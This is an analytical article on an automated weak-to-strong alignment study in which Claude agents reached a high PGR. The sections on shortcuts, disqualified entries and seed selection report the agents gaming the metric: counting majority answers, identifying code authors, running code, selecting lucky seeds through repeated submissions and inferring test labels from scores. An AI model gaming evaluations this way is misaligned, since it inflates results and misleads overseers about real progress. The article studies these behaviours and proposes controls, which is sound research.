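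More detailed guidance made the April agents perform worse. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, agents started full training runs before checking whether an idea's basic assumption held. Asking Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because many were variations on self-training and others sounded good but failed in practice. Both observations come from development runs, which they did not repeat at full scale.

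### A consistency probe and an evolution strategy

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. They don't say which method reached 0.97.

The method with a PGR of 0.93 begins with Contrastive Consistency Search, a way of training a probe without labels. The probe reads the strong model's internal activity for each pair of answers twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Training looks for a pattern in that activity that gives consistent verdicts: if answer A is better when it comes first, it should still be better when it comes second. The full method has six steps:

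1. Train a probe on each layer of the strong model and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Use the weak labels to decide which of the probe's two outputs means "better". Consistency can't settle this, because a probe that gets every answer backwards is just as consistent. The program picks the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each training example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number, ε.
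4. Draw a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often. Fine-tune the strong model on it for one pass, using the weak supervisor's probabilities as targets and showing each pair in both orders.
5. Refine the student with an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the model and moves towards the ones that score better. The score here measures how confident and consistent the student's answers are on 200 unlabelled training examples.
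6. Do all this with 16 random seeds and average the 16 students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

Suppose the probe is 90% confident about an example and the weak supervisor is 70% confident. If they agree, the weight is 0.9. If they disagree and ε is 0.1, the weight is 0.07, so the example will appear about 13 times less often.

For the evolution strategy, let *p* be the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and *q* its probability that B is better when B comes first. The score for the pair is:

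score = (1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. A student with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 favours A in both orders and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that favours whichever answer comes first, with *p* and *q* both 0.9, scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

This formula doesn't measure correctness. A student that confidently chose the worse answer every time, or the longer one, would score as well as one that always chose the better answer. The refinement can only help a student that has already learned roughly the right distinction.

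The weak labels determine what the probe's output means, affect which examples the student sees and provide the targets for fine-tuning. The strong model contributes the consistency signal for the refinement and the probe's pattern, which gives a second prediction to compare with each weak label.

Some of the 0.93 may come from averaging, because an average of 16 models usually predicts better than a single model, whatever labels they learned from. Wen and colleagues don't mention similar averaging for the ceiling model. If the ceiling was a single model, averaging could have raised its score too, which would lower the PGR.

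### Estimating which weak labels are wrong

EM Posterior, the method with a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as unreliable evidence of a hidden correct answer. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden answers and fitting a model to those estimates.

1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, which answer in each pair is better. Use several prompt wordings and both orders, and record how strongly the model favours A or B each time. Three wordings give six readings.
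2. Describe each training example with four numbers: the weak supervisor's confidence, the average of the strong model's readings, how much the readings vary, and whether their average agrees with the weak label.
3. Use these numbers to estimate how reliable the weak label is. The program estimates *t*, the chance that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and *f*, the chance that it picks A when B is better. Since the correct answers are unknown, it looks for the values that make the observed weak labels most likely overall.
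4. Combine the weak label with the strong model's own opinion to get a new probability that A is better. Sharpen the more certain probabilities and soften the doubtful ones.
5. Fine-tune the student on the new probabilities. Then use the student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, and recalculate the probabilities. The method does two rounds of this.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. If the strong model initially gives A a probability *s* of being better, but the weak label says B, the new probability for A is:

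*s*(1 − *t*) / [*s*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)]

The table shows the result when the strong model starts at 70% for A.

| Weak supervisor | Picks A when A is better (*t*) | Picks A when B is better (*f*) | New probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable | 65% | 35% | 56% |
| Very reliable | 90% | 10% | 21% |

A label from an uninformative supervisor has no effect, so the student trains on the strong model's own predictions. A very reliable supervisor's label can override those predictions. When the supervisor's reliability is intermediate, the strong model can still correct a weak label, but with less confidence than in its original prediction.

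### The case for real elicitation

Neither method uses ground-truth labels at any step. People supervising a model more capable than themselves would have the same inputs: labels of uncertain quality, unlabelled examples and the model itself. Both methods also get much of their information from the strong model, as elicitation should.

Asking the strong model for its opinion was probably not enough to get these scores. Wen and colleagues tested a carefully optimised prompt without fine-tuning, and report that most of their baselines had a PGR of about 0.2.

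But both methods treat a weak label as more reliable when the strong model agrees with it, and the two models can agree on a wrong answer. If both models tend to choose longer answers, for instance, the methods will treat the models' shared mistakes as reliable labels. These mistakes resemble the copied errors in Dong and colleagues' simulations.

The correct labels may also have influenced the methods indirectly, because the agents could compare PGRs before choosing many of the details, such as 16 seeds, 200 examples and two rounds.

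The other three methods combine the two sources differently:

- Overlap Density (0.75) keeps the half of the training data on which the weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation. For example, an example ranks higher if similar examples have the same weak label.
- MDL Curriculum (0.68) trains first on the half of the data where the weak supervisor is most confident, then on all of it at half the learning rate.
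- Epiplexity (0.62) measures how much the student's loss on each example falls during training. It moves the labels of the examples with the smallest falls towards 50%.

MDL Curriculum is surprisingly similar in method to one of the human baselines, which trained only on confident weak labels and scored 0.23 at most. The second phase of training may make a big difference. Better settings or a lucky seed could also explain part of the gain, and the published description doesn't show how much each contributed.

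### The human baseline

The two researchers and the nine agents worked under very different conditions.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, 800 agent-hours |
| Methods | Four from earlier papers | Any; total not reported |
| Starting point | Published methods | Code for the human-tuned baselines |
| Submissions | Not reported | Unlimited; total not reported |
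| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The human researchers tuned four baselines: plain training on weak labels, training on confident weak labels, a form of elicitation without labels, and critic training, in which the strong model learns to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge answers. The agents received working versions of these baselines and could modify or combine them, or try something else.

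Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents "outperform human researchers". Their experiment supports the narrower claim that nine agents free to invent methods did far better than two people tuning four known ones. It doesn't show how well the same people would have done with another five days, the same freedom and the ability to score their attempts as often as they wanted.

The agents also worked more hours. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, together they worked 112 hours that week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs may have been similar, though. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour in their later study, and at that rate 112 hours would cost $16,800, excluding computing costs.

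Choosing the best of many scores favours whoever makes more attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their results, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They also say their comparison with people is not direct, because the human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas.

For a rough estimate of the effect in the April study, suppose chance errors in PGR have a typical size of 0.09, as in the earlier example with 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap. The best of 150 equally good methods would then score about 0.24 too high on average. Luck on that scale could turn a true PGR of 0.73 into a measured 0.97, but it couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. A larger distortion would need many more attempts, noisier scores or a process that builds on lucky results, such as training new models from the luckiest old ones.

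### Missing submission counts

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Anthropic says how many submissions the agents made. At two hours per fine-tuning run, 800 agent-hours would allow about 400 runs, and many runs were probably shorter. There could be even more submissions than runs, because an agent can change a few predictions and resubmit them without training anything.

The researchers released their code and data. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the release, lists datasets, baseline methods, an evaluation server and a leaderboard, but no submission counts from the original run. Anyone who repeats the experiment can count the submissions in the new run, but that won't show how many were made in the run that reached 0.97. SourcePulse also warns that one way of running the agents on a local machine may give them access to the correct labels, which would invalidate their scores.

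A full log would show how many attempts came before the best one, and whether PGR rose with new ideas or with small changes to old ones. Wen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They tracked the length of the agents' code and had Claude rate its complexity. Both rose at first, then levelled off while PGR kept rising, so the agents were not just adding more and more techniques. This doesn't rule out overfitting to the test, because switching to a luckier seed or a better-suited setting adds no code.

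### Disqualified entries

Some of the agents' submissions got high scores through reward hacking. Anthropic says this does not invalidate the results because it "detected and disqualified these entries".

That statement follows one example from the maths test and one from the coding test, but the 0.97 comes from the chat test. Wen and colleagues also report agents picking lucky random seeds and working out test labels from returned scores, and both tricks could work on chat data. They don't say how many chat entries used these tricks or whether they removed any.

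If the disqualification covered every test, the 0.97 did not come from an entry the human researchers recognised as a hack. But they had not predicted any of the hacks before the run, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic gives no detection rate and doesn't explain how it distinguished ordinary tuning from picking a lucky seed.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn that when training rewards automated researchers for work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Something similar can happen when agents compete for the highest PGR and reviewers remove only the hacks they recognise, because an unrecognised hack keeps its high score and stays near the top. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April study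 as an example of agents optimising an alignment measure. They say people still have to judge whether such agents are improving what the measure is meant to track or only raising the score.

Disqualifying an entry also doesn't remove what the agents learned from it. They shared findings and code, so a setting that one agent chose using leaked labels could end up in another agent's otherwise legitimate method.

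The agents may also have contributed their own knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than the four-billion-parameter student and could judge many of the chat answers itself. If an agent built its own judgements into the training data, the student could improve without making better use of the weak labels. Chen and colleagues banned this in their later study. Wen and colleagues mention no such rule, though none of the five methods they describe appears to do it.

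The most direct check would be a single test of the exact entry that scored 0.97, on chat comparisons that no agent had used. Wen and colleagues don't report such a test. They instead tried two of the agents' methods on the maths and coding data, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods.

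## Shortcuts in the math and coding tests

In the maths and coding tests that Wen and colleagues kept out of the main search, the model has to judge whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The maths problems came from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection, except those in the OOD split, which came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American competition for secondary-school students. The coding problems came from *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of about 26,000 programming problems, many from competition websites. Training used the easier problems and the OOD split used the harder ones.

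Wen and colleagues worked hard to make the tests difficult to game. They made sure that a model couldn't pass just by remembering its pretraining data. In the coding test, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level, because a model could otherwise score well by assuming that solutions to hard problems are wrong. They also took the solutions from several language models, so that one model's style wouldn't bias the test.

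The agents still found three shortcuts: counting answers, recognising who wrote the code, and running it.

### The most frequent answer

In the maths test, an agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct. According to Anthropic, it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to always choose that answer.

Suppose the data contain ten solutions to one problem. Four end in 42, two end in 17, and the other four end in four different numbers. The rule accepts the solutions that end in 42 and rejects the rest.

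| Correct answer | Verdicts the rule gets right |
|---|---|
| 42 | 10 of 10 |
| 17 | 4 of 10 |
| A number that no solution gives | 6 of 10 |

In the last case, the rule has the wrong answer but still correctly rejects the six solutions that give other wrong answers. This makes it more robust on hard problems than one might expect.

*TTRL* (2025) trains a model on unlabelled questions by rewarding answers that match the model's own most frequent one. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the most frequent answer was at first correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the right-or-wrong verdicts based on it were accurate. The verdicts were mostly accurate because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that few matched the most frequent one.

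*TR-ICRL* (2026) uses the same kind of vote to give a model feedback in its prompt, and reports a smaller effect. On AIME 2024, the most frequent answer was right for 16.56% of problems, while 71.71% of the verdicts were accurate. The corresponding figures for AIME 2025 were 20.00% and 73.33%.

These figures probably overstate how well the rule works, because most of the answers were wrong. If a model gets 10% of problems right, rejecting every answer it gives is 90% accurate. A test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions would remove that advantage.

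However, balancing the labels within each problem would make the rule even better. If four of eight solutions are correct, those four give the same answer, and the other four could only tie with them by all giving the same wrong answer.

One way to prevent this is to include exactly one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, so that neither answer appears more often. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Wen and colleagues don't say how many solutions they included for each maths problem.

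### Recognising who wrote the code

Taking coding solutions from several language models created a new link between which model wrote a solution and whether it was correct, because some models write correct code more often than others. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by model and which groups had more correct ones.

Suppose four models each wrote a quarter of the solutions and were correct 85%, 65%, 35% and 15% of the time. Half of the solutions are correct, so the test looks balanced. But a rule that accepts everything by the first two models and rejects everything by the other two is right 75% of the time.

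Balancing each difficulty level separately doesn't help either. In the next example, two models each write 100 solutions at each level. The test's designers then discard some at random until half of those left are correct.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Better model, before balancing | 90 correct, 10 wrong | 40 correct, 60 wrong |
| Worse model, before balancing | 60 correct, 40 wrong | 10 correct, 90 wrong |
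| Better model, after balancing | 30 correct, 10 wrong | 40 correct, 20 wrong |
| Worse model, after balancing | 20 correct, 40 wrong | 10 correct, 30 wrong |
| Accuracy of accepting only the better model's code | 70% | 70% |

The better model fails on most of the hard problems, but most of its solutions that remain after balancing are correct. The rule therefore works as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

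Other research shows that code carries strong traces of the model that wrote it. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that identified which model wrote a program with 95.8% accuracy among five models and 88.5% among 20. Removing comments and shortening variable names made little difference, because the classifier also relied on the programs' structure. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) reports that even a fairly simple classifier, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 97.56% for the best neural network.

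All these classifiers learned from programs whose authors were known. The agents had to find the groups themselves, and Wen and colleagues don't report how accurate their grouping was.

They also don't explain how the agents found out which groups to trust. The weak labels would be enough to work this out. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on both correct and incorrect code, it will accept about 57% of the solutions in a group that is 85% correct, but only 43% in a group that is 15% correct. With a few hundred solutions in each group, that difference is easy to see. An agent using the shortcut this way would use the weak labels only to make one decision per group.

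### Running the code

The simplest shortcut was to write tests for each program and run them to check whether its results were right, which requires neither the weak supervisor nor the strong student.

Checking a program with unit tests is also close to how TACO defines a correct solution. Li and colleagues ran the solutions they had collected against unit tests, each of which gives a program an input and compares its output with the expected one, and discarded the solutions that failed. An agent that writes its own unit tests repeats much the same procedure without needing access to the hidden labels.

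A grader that writes only a few tests may give less reliable verdicts. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on a dataset similar to TACO, where the rate of false positives (wrong programs that pass every test) was as high as 60% with about 20 tests per problem and fell to about 4% with more than 200. Problems in TACO's test set have about 202 tests on average, and those in its training set have about 52.

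### Why PGR rewards shortcuts

If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling 80%, a rule that scores 78% without using any weak label gets

PGR = (78 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.9

A student that had learned to judge solutions from the weak labels, and also scored 78%, would get the same PGR.

Some shortcuts can score higher than the ceiling model. A ceiling model that judges one solution at a time can't count how often an answer occurs elsewhere in the data, and it can't run code. If running the code gave the right verdict 96% of the time, that shortcut would have a PGR of 1.8.

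Authorship is different because the ceiling model can detect an author's style in each solution. If it learns from the correct labels that a certain style usually goes with correct code, the shortcut raises the ceiling model's score too. Part of the gap between supervisor and ceiling then comes from recognising authors, and a student can recover that part without learning to check code.

### Why the OOD split missed them

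Researchers often use OOD data to detect shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps on data like the training data but fails on OOD data. In its main example, a neural network has to tell pictures of stars from moons. The network could use their shape, but the moons are also smaller and appear in different places, so it could count white pixels or use location instead. Testing it on stars and moons of random sizes would expose a network that counts pixels, but one that uses location would still pass unless the locations changed too.

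For their out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, Wen and colleagues changed the difficulty of the problems, and in maths also their source, but kept the patterns behind the shortcuts. Correct answers to AIME problems still agree with one another, better models still write more of the correct programs, and harder programs still run. Wen and colleagues found that high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also worked on the OOD data, and they conclude that a simple OOD test can't detect such methods.

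Harder problems may even make it easier to tell which model wrote a solution. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of four language models had written a program. It was more accurate on hard problems than on easy ones in five of six categories. For maths and logic, its accuracy was 85.42% on easy problems and 90.02% on hard ones. They suggest that easy problems often have one standard solution that every model writes in nearly the same way.

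Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests do expose a shortcut when the new data break the pattern it relies on. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that score answers about images. Some had learned to rely mostly on the text and made little use of the image, which worked on data similar to their training data but failed on OOD data.

### Whether the shortcuts are cheating

Wen and colleagues count all three shortcuts as reward hacking, but some are more useful than others outside the experiment.

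The coding test stands in for future tasks on which people have no reliable way to check an AI system's work. Running a program is a sound way to check it, but a method that depends on a reliable check can't help with those tasks. Its score also doesn't measure whether weak labels can bring out a strong model's abilities.

Picking the most frequent answer is harder to call a shortcut, because agreement between answers is evidence that they are correct and can improve a model. *TTRL* reports that a small Qwen model rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training on its own majority votes. Counting answers in the maths test would arguably be a form of elicitation if the strong student had written the solutions. But the agent used solutions that came with the data, so the strong model didn't need to do any maths. The rule also fails whenever most solvers make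 the same mistake, which is a major worry with human supervisors.

Authorship is the hardest shortcut to defend. A reviewer who approves everything a good programmer writes will never find that programmer's mistakes, even though it is reasonable to trust a good programmer more than a bad one. A rule based on authorship would also need revising whenever a new model appeared or an old one improved.

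The researchers had foreseen none of these hacks, and their patches led to new ones, so they ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to hack. The chat format rules out two of the shortcuts. Each example has only two answers, so there is no majority, and there is usually no code to run. Authorship could still be a shortcut, because chat answers may also show which model wrote them, and some models write better answers than others.

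### Controls that would reveal a shortcut

The most direct control is to replace the weak labels with random ones, rerun the method otherwise unchanged, and see how much of the score remains. The next table illustrates this for the coding test with invented accuracies, including a weak score of 60% and a ceiling of 80%.

| Method | PGR with real weak labels | PGR with random labels |
|---|---|---|
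| Plain fine-tuning on weak labels | 0.5 (70% accuracy) | −0.5 (50%) |
| Running the code | 1.8 (96%) | 1.8 (96%) |
| Grouping by author, with weak labels deciding which groups to trust | 0.75 (75%) | −0.5 on average (50%) |

A method that learns from the weak labels should fall to chance, which here is a PGR of −0.5 rather than 0. Running the code gets the same score either way, so the weak labels contributed nothing. Taking the most frequent answer would also keep its score in the maths test.

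The control misses the authorship shortcut when the shortcut relies on the weak labels, because random labels don't indicate which authors' solutions to trust. To catch it, researchers could include equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions by each author. A rule that gives all of an author's solutions the same verdict would then score 50%.

Other papers have used similar controls. *The Devil Is in the Details* tested its reward models without images to find out how much they relied on text. *TR-ICRL* compared feedback based on majority votes with misleading feedback. Accuracy was between 70% and 71.5% with the majority-vote feedback and mostly below 69% with the misleading feedback. Even misleading feedback was better than none, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the feedback being right. Comparing only against the model without feedback would not have shown this.

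A high score with random labels doesn't always mean that a method uses a shortcut. Some methods, including one of the baselines that Wen and colleagues tuned, are designed to elicit a model's knowledge without any labels. Replacing the strong model with a much weaker one is a further control that can separate these methods from shortcuts. A method that elicits the strong model's knowledge should get worse, while shortcuts such as counting answers or running code should work as well as before.

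The opposite approach is to use labels that only the supervisor could know. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun, but the model is told only to pick the better poem. A label-free method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model judges poems. If a weak supervisor learned this rule and labelled new pairs, a student could do well only by learning from those labels, so the task would test whether a method can pass on what the supervisor knows. It would be an unfair test of elicitation, because the strong model doesn't already know the rule.

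Researchers can also add a misleading cue on purpose. Canavan and colleagues changed some prompts so that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the cue was extra punctuation instead, the methods usually lost less than five points. One of them was the consistency probe that the agents used in their chat method, which had a PGR of 0.93. Methods like this can pick up an irrelevant cue even when no agent is looking for a shortcut.

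All of these controls need correct labels, so whoever runs them should hide the results from the agents. An agent that can see its control scores can search for a shortcut that also passes the controls.

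## Choosing the best random seed through repeated submissions

Picking a lucky random seed needs no pattern in the data, so it can raise scores on the chat task as easily as on maths or coding. Wen and colleagues describe an agent that turned this into a loop:

1. Train models with many different random seeds.
2. Submit their predictions and keep the model with the highest PGR.
3. Use that model to train the next generation of models, then start again.

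They call this an extreme case and don't say how often it happened or how far it raised PGR. The loop depends on unlimited submissions, and they admit that allowing these meant "our test set is a validation set", which is a set researchers use to choose between models during development. The 0.97 is therefore a validation score, whether or not an agent deliberately picked seeds.

### Why the best of many runs scores too high

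Suppose a method's true PGR is 0.60, and each run is equally likely to score above or below that by chance, independently of the others. The best of ten runs scores below 0.60 only if all ten do, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

More generally, if *F*(*x*) is the probability that one run scores below *x*, the probability that the best of *N* runs does is *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times. When the errors follow a bell curve, the average of the best score works out as

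expected best score = true PGR + *m*(*N*) × standard deviation

where *m*(*N*) is about 1.54 for 10 runs, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Runs | Expected best PGR | Excess over the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

Every row uses the same method. The excess grows quickly at first and then very slowly, with the first ten runs adding more than the next ninety.

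Errors in the weak score and the ceiling matter less here. If the server uses the same two scores for every submission, their errors are also the same each time, so choosing the best submission can't exploit them. This lowers the earlier estimate for the best of 150 equally good methods from 0.24 to about 0.19.

Differences between seeds can be large enough to look like progress. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports results from 10,000 seeds for one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a difference that many computer vision researchers would consider significant. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, the luckiest run of the largest model did as well after one million training steps as the unluckiest did after two million. Someone who compared those two runs could believe they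 had found a way to train twice as fast.

### Luck that passes to the next generation

The third step of the agent's loop can make the bias much larger. New models that learn from the winner's answers, or start from its weights, will tend to repeat its judgements, including doubtful ones that happened to be right on the test questions.

Suppose each generation has ten seeds, and the next generation inherits half of the winner's advantage over its generation's average. The average PGR rises by about 0.04 per generation, and the best model in the fifth generation scores about 0.83. A single round of 50 seeds uses the same number of submissions but reaches only about 0.71. If the inherited advantage is all luck, PGR on new questions is still 0.60 after five generations.

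The one-half is an invented figure, and some of what the new models inherit may be real improvement. But the example shows that the size of the bias depends both on the number of submissions and on whether later attempts build on the luck of earlier ones.

### Sampling error, training luck and real differences

A high score can come from any of the following:

- **Error from the shared test sample.** The test questions may happen to suit the method. This raises the scores of all its runs together, so trying more seeds can't exploit it, but it can mislead someone who is choosing between methods.
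- **Luck in training.** Each model makes slightly different mistakes, and one model's mistakes may happen to fall on fewer of the test questions. That model will do no better than the others on new questions.
- **Real differences between trained models.** Some seeds lead to a better model, which will also do better on new questions of the same kind.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured how much of the variation between seeds carries over to other test images. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. After full training, the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. For networks trained only briefly, however, a seed that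 did well on one half usually did well on the other.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model from Google, 1,000 times each to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviations below are in percentage points of accuracy. The ratio of their squares is the share of the variance between seeds that is real. The last column applies that share to the example above, in which the best of 100 runs has a measured PGR of 0.73.

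| Training | Standard deviation on the test | Real standard deviation | Real share of variance | Expected PGR on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full training | 0.15 | 0.033 | 5% | 0.61 |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% | 0.61 |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning the larger BERT was unstable, with some runs much worse than others, so picking a good seed produced a better model. For the other two, picking a good seed raised the score but hardly improved the model.

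Whether a seed that does well on one test set does well on another can also depend on the data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares seeds by how often a model provably keeps its answer when an image changes slightly. The correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for images of frost on Mars.

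The chat task could fall anywhere in this range. Fine-tuning a language model is sometimes unstable, and part of the chat test is an OOD split. Jordan found larger real differences between seeds when the test data differed from the training data. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. An agent that picks seeds by their OOD scores may therefore find a model that really is better on that OOD data, but not on other data.

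Jordan also gives a formula for the amount of luck to expect in a task with two possible answers, such as the chat task. When real differences between seeds are small, the variance in test accuracy is about

error rate / (2 × number of test questions)

If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.60 has an error rate of 28%. On a test with 1,400 questions, the formula gives a standard deviation of one percentage point in accuracy, or 0.05 in PGR, as in the example. The formula assumes that an answer chosen by 70% of runs, for instance, is right about 70% of the time. This may not hold for students trained on weak labels, because a supervisor's systematic mistakes can make nearly every run wrong on the same questions. Scores would then vary less between seeds than the formula predicts.

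### A good model is not a good method

Even when a lucky seed produces a truly better model, that model's score overstates how well the method works on average. In the last row of the table, the chosen model has a PGR of about 0.71, but the method's PGR is still 0.60, which is what anyone training one new model with it should expect.

Using correct labels to search for a good seed shouldn't count as part of a weak-to-strong method, because those labels are supposed to be unavailable. In ordinary machine learning, where developers have correct labels, counting the search is often reasonable. A weak-to-strong method could choose its seed without them, by agreement with the weak labels or by the consistency of the student's answers.

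It is also legitimate to average the predictions of models with different seeds, as the agents' 0.93 method does, because this uses every seed instead of selecting models by their scores.

To measure the method itself, researchers can fix its settings, train several models with new seeds and report the average score. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.05, the average of five new runs has a standard error of about 0.02. Using new seeds removes the advantage of the lucky seed, but not any advantage from settings that the agent chose using the same test. Removing that advantage also requires testing the new runs on new questions.

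### Adaptive overfitting and the reusable holdout

Correcting for the best of 100 runs is fairly easy if the researcher chose all 100 before seeing any scores, but much harder if each attempt depends on earlier results. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that with ten thousand test examples, there is little to worry about if the experimenter designs every model before testing any of them, but that this no longer holds once earlier scores shape later models.

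Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how badly this can go wrong. (A holdout is a set of examples kept out of training for checking results.) They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and gave every example a random label. Nothing in the data could predict the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An imaginary analyst then did the following:

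1. Split the data into a training set and a holdout of 10,000 examples each.
2. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in both sets.
3. Keep attributes whose correlations point the same way in both and are large enough in each.
4. Take the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set, and let them vote on each label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The analyst never trained on the holdout in the usual sense, and used it only to confirm that each attribute seemed to work. Each confirmation slightly favoured attributes that matched the holdout by chance, and the vote added up 500 of these small effects. An agent that keeps every small change that raises PGR accumulates chance gains in a similar way.

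Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. It builds on their earlier paper *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began the formal study of the problem. When the analyst asks about a model, Thresholdout compares the model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout:

- If the two are close, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the holdout agrees.
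- If they are far apart, it returns the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and counts this against a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Random noise in the threshold also hides the exact cutoff for "close". Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst can safely use such a holdout to answer a huge number of questions, as long as they don't overfit to the training set too often. In their experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy.

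The automated researchers had no correct training labels, so Thresholdout would need some changes to work for them. The server could hold two labelled sets, return ordinary scores on one and use the other only to confirm them. The theory allows this, because the accuracy that Thresholdout checks can come from any source. Precision would be a bigger problem, because Dwork and colleagues set the threshold at four percentage points in their experiment, and an error of that size on a 20-point gap changes PGR by 0.2.

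### Evidence that reused tests hold up

Despite these warnings, researchers have reused public tests for years with surprisingly little harm. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had relied on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of old and new models.

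Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test, but the models kept almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and each point on the old ImageNet test with about 1.1. If the drop came from researchers fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

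Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they built another version of the ImageNet test from the images that human labellers agreed on most, average accuracy was about two percentage points higher than on the original. They could not rule out that reuse of the original test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because this would leave the models' ranking unchanged.

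*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. Kaggle usually splits each test at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the private part decides the winner. A model that has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part.

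In the most popular contests scored by accuracy, some with tens of thousands of submissions, public and private scores were nearly the same. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the scores usually differed by about one percentage point or less. The clearest exceptions were contests with very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples, or with a split between public and private examples that was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. They also question whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable.

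Some overfitting may still have occurred. In many contests, public and private scores differed by more than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, but the differences were too small to change the overall conclusions.

One possible reason is that people try similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing the best one gains little from luck. People may also pay attention only to clear improvements, which limits how much information they take from the test.

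### Why automated search may differ

Automated search doesn't always cause overfitting either. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of programs that search for good training settings, finds no overfitting in about 60% of runs. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested research agents running Claude on eight datasets, including one for reward models. The agents had as many as several hundred attempts per task and saw only their scores on a validation set. Their scores on data they had never used stayed close to their validation scores.

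Bertran and colleagues suggest that good strategies are simple. They had another copy of Claude summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), then gave the summary and the training data to a fresh agent. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A strategy that fits in so few words can't contain much information about particular validation examples.

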